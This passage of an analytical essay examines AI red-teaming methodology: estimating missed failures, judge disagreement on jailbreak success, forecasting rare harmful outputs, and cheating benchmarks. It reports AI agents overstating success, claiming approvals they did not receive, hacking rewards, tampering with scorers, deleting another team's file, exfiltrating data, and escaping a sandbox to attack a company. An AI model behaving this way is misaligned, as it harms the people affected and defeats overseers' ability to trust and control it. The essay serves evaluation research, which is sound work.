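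*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure mode, and the bound remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. It can also handle sessions with several failures. But such a bound isn't automatically valid when the tester keeps changing what to look for.

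An estimate of what a red team has missed can cover only failures that its search could have found. If the team tests only in English, even a perfect estimate would leave out failures that appear only in other languages.

### Free discovery and strict confirmation

Red teamers can accept most of this and still object to rules about how they search. A good red teamer follows hunches, drops unpromising ideas and spends a day on one strange output. A sampling plan would prevent much of this work, so red teamers would rather search however they like and apply strict rules only when someone wants to make a claim about a class of failures.

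The sampling view already allows a class of failure to come from anywhere. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends much the same arrangement for science in general, with researchers exploring one dataset freely and confirming their hypotheses on a separate one before publication.

But confirmation can only correct claims that someone has made. It can't reveal a class of failure that the team didn't look for because its instructions focused on others, or turn an adaptive search into a sound estimate of the failures that remain. It also takes a lot of work if the search produces many false leads, as ProbeAgent's did. So it seems reasonable to ask red teamers to record their instructions, every attempt and every class they considered. Keeping these records need not restrict what they try.

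The remaining disagreement is whether free search finds more real classes of failure than planned search for the same money. An experiment could answer this. Several teams would test the same model with equal budgets. Half would search freely, and half would follow a plan that spreads their effort over topics, languages and types of user. An independent group would test every candidate class on fresh inputs with matched controls, and each team's budget would also pay for these tests.

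If the free teams found more confirmed classes, or more serious ones, the red teamers would be right to resist rules for discovery. If the planned teams did as well and also found classes that every free team missed, developers would have a good reason to plan at least part of the search. The same experiment would test the estimates of what remains unfound. If a free team's estimate was 10% but 40% of the failures found by the planned teams belonged to classes it had never seen, its estimate would have been a poor guide to the model's other weaknesses.

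## Do failure classes carry over to other models, judges and real use?

A failure class that passes a test on a confirmation set has been shown to hold for only one model, one judge and one source of prompts. Developers usually want to rely on it more widely, but they replace their models every few months, other teams use other judges, and real users write prompts that no tester thought of. Any one of these changes could mean the class no longer holds, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

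### Other models

Models trained on similar text in similar ways may well share weaknesses. ProbeAgent's results show some signs of this, since agents with the same model or harness shared groups of failures more often than other agents did. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested the idea more directly by grouping tasks according to which models fail them.

Saban collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 benchmark tasks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models got wrong. Each task has a list of which models passed and which failed. The wording counts for only a small part of a task's embedding, so tasks with similar lists end up in the same cluster, even if one is a science question and the other a maths problem. Most of the 25 clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

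To see whether the clusters carry over, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and predicted which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. Saban scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher risk score to a cluster the model fails than to one it passes, where guessing scores 0.5. Predicting from the majority of the other models scored 0.74, and predicting from the single most similar model scored 0.88. Saban suggests that developers could predict a new model's weaknesses this way without testing it, though they would need to know something about the new model to tell which older one it resembles.

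The clusters also helped with small tests. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, Saban could rank the missing model's weaknesses fairly accurately, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation to it. Spreading the tasks over the benchmarks gave 0.64, and choosing them at random gave 0.34. With 100 tasks, the clusters had no advantage over the benchmarks.

However, Saban's figures suggest that much of the agreement between models comes from the grading. All four leading models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Yet much older models answer most MMLU questions correctly, and all four models failed only 4 of the 164 tasks from HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. A fault in the grading or the instructions is therefore more likely than a shared weakness. MBPP and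 MMLU supply 946 of the 1,253 tasks, or 75%. If a grader marks good answers wrong, it will probably do so for every model, and the resulting clusters will appear to carry over very well.

The prediction was also much better for some models than others. For the six models that Saban tested directly, a related method scored between 0.95 and 1.00. For the 12 older open models, Saban used results from a public leaderboard that covered only three of the six benchmarks, and the lowest score was 0.51. Saban attributes the difference to the missing data. The shared grading could also explain part of it, as could the presence of closely related models among the six, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

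It is reasonable to expect models of similar strength and origin to fail on many of the same tasks, so it makes sense to test a new model first for its predecessor's failure classes. There is no good evidence yet that these classes carry over to much stronger models, and Saban does not claim that they do. Two models may also fail the same tasks for different reasons, so a fix for one may not help the other.

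### Other judges

Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be validly compared only if each rate accurately measures its own underlying probability. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge alone can change the rate. They used two attacks to send the 520 AdvBench requests to two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and had eight automated judges mark the same answers.

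One of the attacks, GCG, adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. The first author also labelled all 1,040 answers to this attack by hand. The table shows the attack success rates according to the hand labels and the two judges that disagreed most about the models.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
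| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher could conclude from the HarmBench classifier that Llama 3 was the safer model, and from OpenAI Moderation that it was the less safe one. The hand labels show little difference between the models. Only the gap found by OpenAI Moderation remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

More important for failure classes, the judges' mistakes were concentrated in particular subjects. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 hand-labelled failures, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that were not hand-labelled as failures. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A slice discovery program could therefore overlook a weakness on misinformation if it used the HarmBench classifier, or report a weakness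 on bombs based largely on refusals if it used OpenAI Moderation.

High overall agreement can hide this problem. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 89% of the answers, mostly because they agreed the attack had failed. But they split on 39 of the 48 answers hand-labeled as successes.

Some of these splits were over what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. For one judge that rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or higher, but 1.3% counting only 5s.

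One person wrote the labels, so they are only a reference point. The study also used only English requests from one dataset. Still, it shows that a small difference between two models may not hold under a different judge, though large differences can. Under every judge, the other attack, which disables part of the model's internal mechanism for refusing, had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's.

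With agents, testers can sometimes check the judge against a record of what the agent did. Saban looked at 630 runs in which agents followed instructions that ended with a command to send data out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. For one type of attack, a language model judge rated 73% to 100% of the runs as successful, depending on the target model. The sandbox recorded no network commands in those runs, because the agents had only described the script or pretended to run it. For another type, the judge counted no successes in 30 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the sandbox recorded network commands in 30% of them.

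The tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contain planted loopholes, and a program can detect whether the agent used one. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion, but only for those loopholes. For other failures, a team that changes its judge should re-mark the stored outputs for both the failure class and its controls. This takes little compute because the team doesn't have to run the target model again.

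### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the smaller test to predict failures at the scale of release, even if that test produced none.

They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will show the unwanted behaviour in a single answer to that query, rather than recording only whether the query failed. Two queries may both look safe after one answer even though one has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing and the other one in a million, and that difference is informative even if neither has failed yet.

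The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line. If the highest of the original probabilities among a set of queries is 10 to the power of −*k*, the line implies that *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

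Here is an invented example with a test of 1,000 queries, simplified to two measured points:

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) | 6 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | 4 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 (forecast) | 2.67 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) | 1.78 |

Each *k* is two thirds of the previous one. The tester would probably see no harmful answers in the test, but should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

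Many small risks can add up, even when no single query looks dangerous. If the model answers 100,000 queries once each, and each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

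The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. In many of those cases, the forecast and the true value were probably both tiny, so the error matters less. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

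In a smaller test that was closer to what a developer needs, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

They also tested queries that weren't attacks, using 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model a role, such as health assistant). The unwanted behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 percentage points when no prompt in the test had reached 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

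These results are good evidence that testers can extrapolate from a small sample to one up to a thousand times larger. But the "deployment" queries in the experiments came from the same generator as the test queries, so the results aren't direct evidence about real use.

### When real queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues state that their method requires the test queries and the real ones to come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways.

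A forecast can be badly wrong even when the test queries differ only slightly from real ones. Suppose one real query in 10,000 belongs to a class that the test left out, and the model answers half of those queries harmfully. Among 100,000 real queries, about ten would come from this class and about five would get harmful answers. The forecast in the invented example would still put the worst query at 1 in 60, and more test queries from the same source wouldn't correct it because they would leave out the same class.

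Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small beta test. They also suggest monitoring a model after release by updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Both suggestions are sensible, though past usage can't include the users that a new ability will attract.

For common failures, it may be simpler to measure them directly in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for bad behaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, and around 2% a severe case of evading oversight, such as claiming an approval that a reviewing agent had not given. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so the rates may differ at other companies. But a developer with usage logs could measure its own rates for any clearly described class.

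Public complaints are much weaker evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. As in the role-play example, these are shares of failures, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. The reports could help a red team decide which failures to look for, but they can't show how often those failures happen.

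### From striking cases to general tendencies

People often generalize from a failure to the conclusion that the model tends to deceive, cheat or seek power. Summerfield and colleagues criticize this step in research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. They find that researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory. The same three faults damaged the ape language research.

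The third fault, which may be the hardest to fix, is that without a theory of what scheming is, nobody can say in advance which behaviour would be evidence against it. A model that disobeys an instruction seems to be scheming, but one that obeys may seem to be hiding its intentions. If any result can fit the conclusion that a model is scheming, collecting more cases won't settle whether it is.

Red teamers don't need a control group when a single violation is enough to refute a promise, such as the promise that an email agent never forwards passwords. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident is enough to show that the sandbox didn't hold, but it doesn't show how often such agents would attack anyone or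 whether later models would.

A claim about a tendency needs evidence that behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in others. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of trouble where the stakes are higher. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* supports this with an experiment in which models trained to cheat on tasks where cheating does little harm then cheated much more than before on tasks where it does serious harm. This answers part of the criticism, because the experiment compares models before and after training instead of relying on a few memorable transcripts.

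But the researchers had trained that tendency into the model. A model that cheats occasionally without such training may do so only under particular conditions. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports that small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in a test of four scenarios. If wording matters that much, knowing when a model cheats may be more useful for prediction than knowing that it has a general tendency to cheat.

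### What Gray Swan's average describes

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%.

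Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so the average describes the 25 situations they chose, each with equal weight. It doesn't estimate how often a model would cheat in a company's ordinary work unless that work contains the same mix. A model that cheated every time in the shared-store scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A company that used it only to clean up shared storage might see it cheat constantly, while a company that never used it for that might see no cheating. Another model could also score 4% by cheating occasionally in every scenario,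 so the equal scores of the two Claude models don't show that they share any failure class.

The choice of scenarios also adds uncertainty. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If all of a model's cheating came from one scenario in 25, a new set of 25 from the same source could easily contain zero or two such scenarios, giving a score of 0% or 8%. Repeating the original scenarios more times would not reduce this uncertainty.

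The largest differences between models depend much less on the mix of scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate averages 0.8% over 25 scenarios, so the 25 rates add up to about 0.2, and it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of runs in any scenario. The rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash add up to 15.7, so it must have cheated at least sometimes in 16 or more scenarios. Astra would still cheat far less than Flash under most mixes of these scenarios, but we can't say the same about models whose averages are only a few percentage points apart.

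A low cheating score also doesn't imply good behaviour in general. Faisal notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating scores, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which measures whether hidden instructions in outside text can hijack an agent. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer can at least weight them by the kinds of work its own agents do.

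### A study that changes one thing at a time

Nobody seems to have tested the same set of failure classes on a different model, with a different judge and in real use. A developer could do this with about 20 classes that had already passed a confirmation test with matched controls. The developer would keep the class descriptions the same and change the model, judge and setting separately, to see which change stopped a class from carrying over.

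Researchers would first run the same prompts on the model's successor, on an unrelated model of similar strength and on a much stronger one. Next, they would have several judges mark the original outputs, including people working from two different written definitions of harm. Finally, they would draw matching prompts and controls from usage logs and run them on the original model with the original judge. A class would carry over if the model still failed clearly more often inside the class than on the controls, even if the absolute failure rate changed a great deal.

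The researchers could also use the logs to test forecasts fairly. Before a release, they would publish a forecast of how many matching queries and how many failures they expected for each class in the first month, then count both when the month ended. If the number of queries was wrong but the failure rate within the class was right, the test prompts would have been adequate and the developer would need a better estimate of what users ask. If the failure rate was wrong, users' prompts within the class must differ from the ones the testers wrote.
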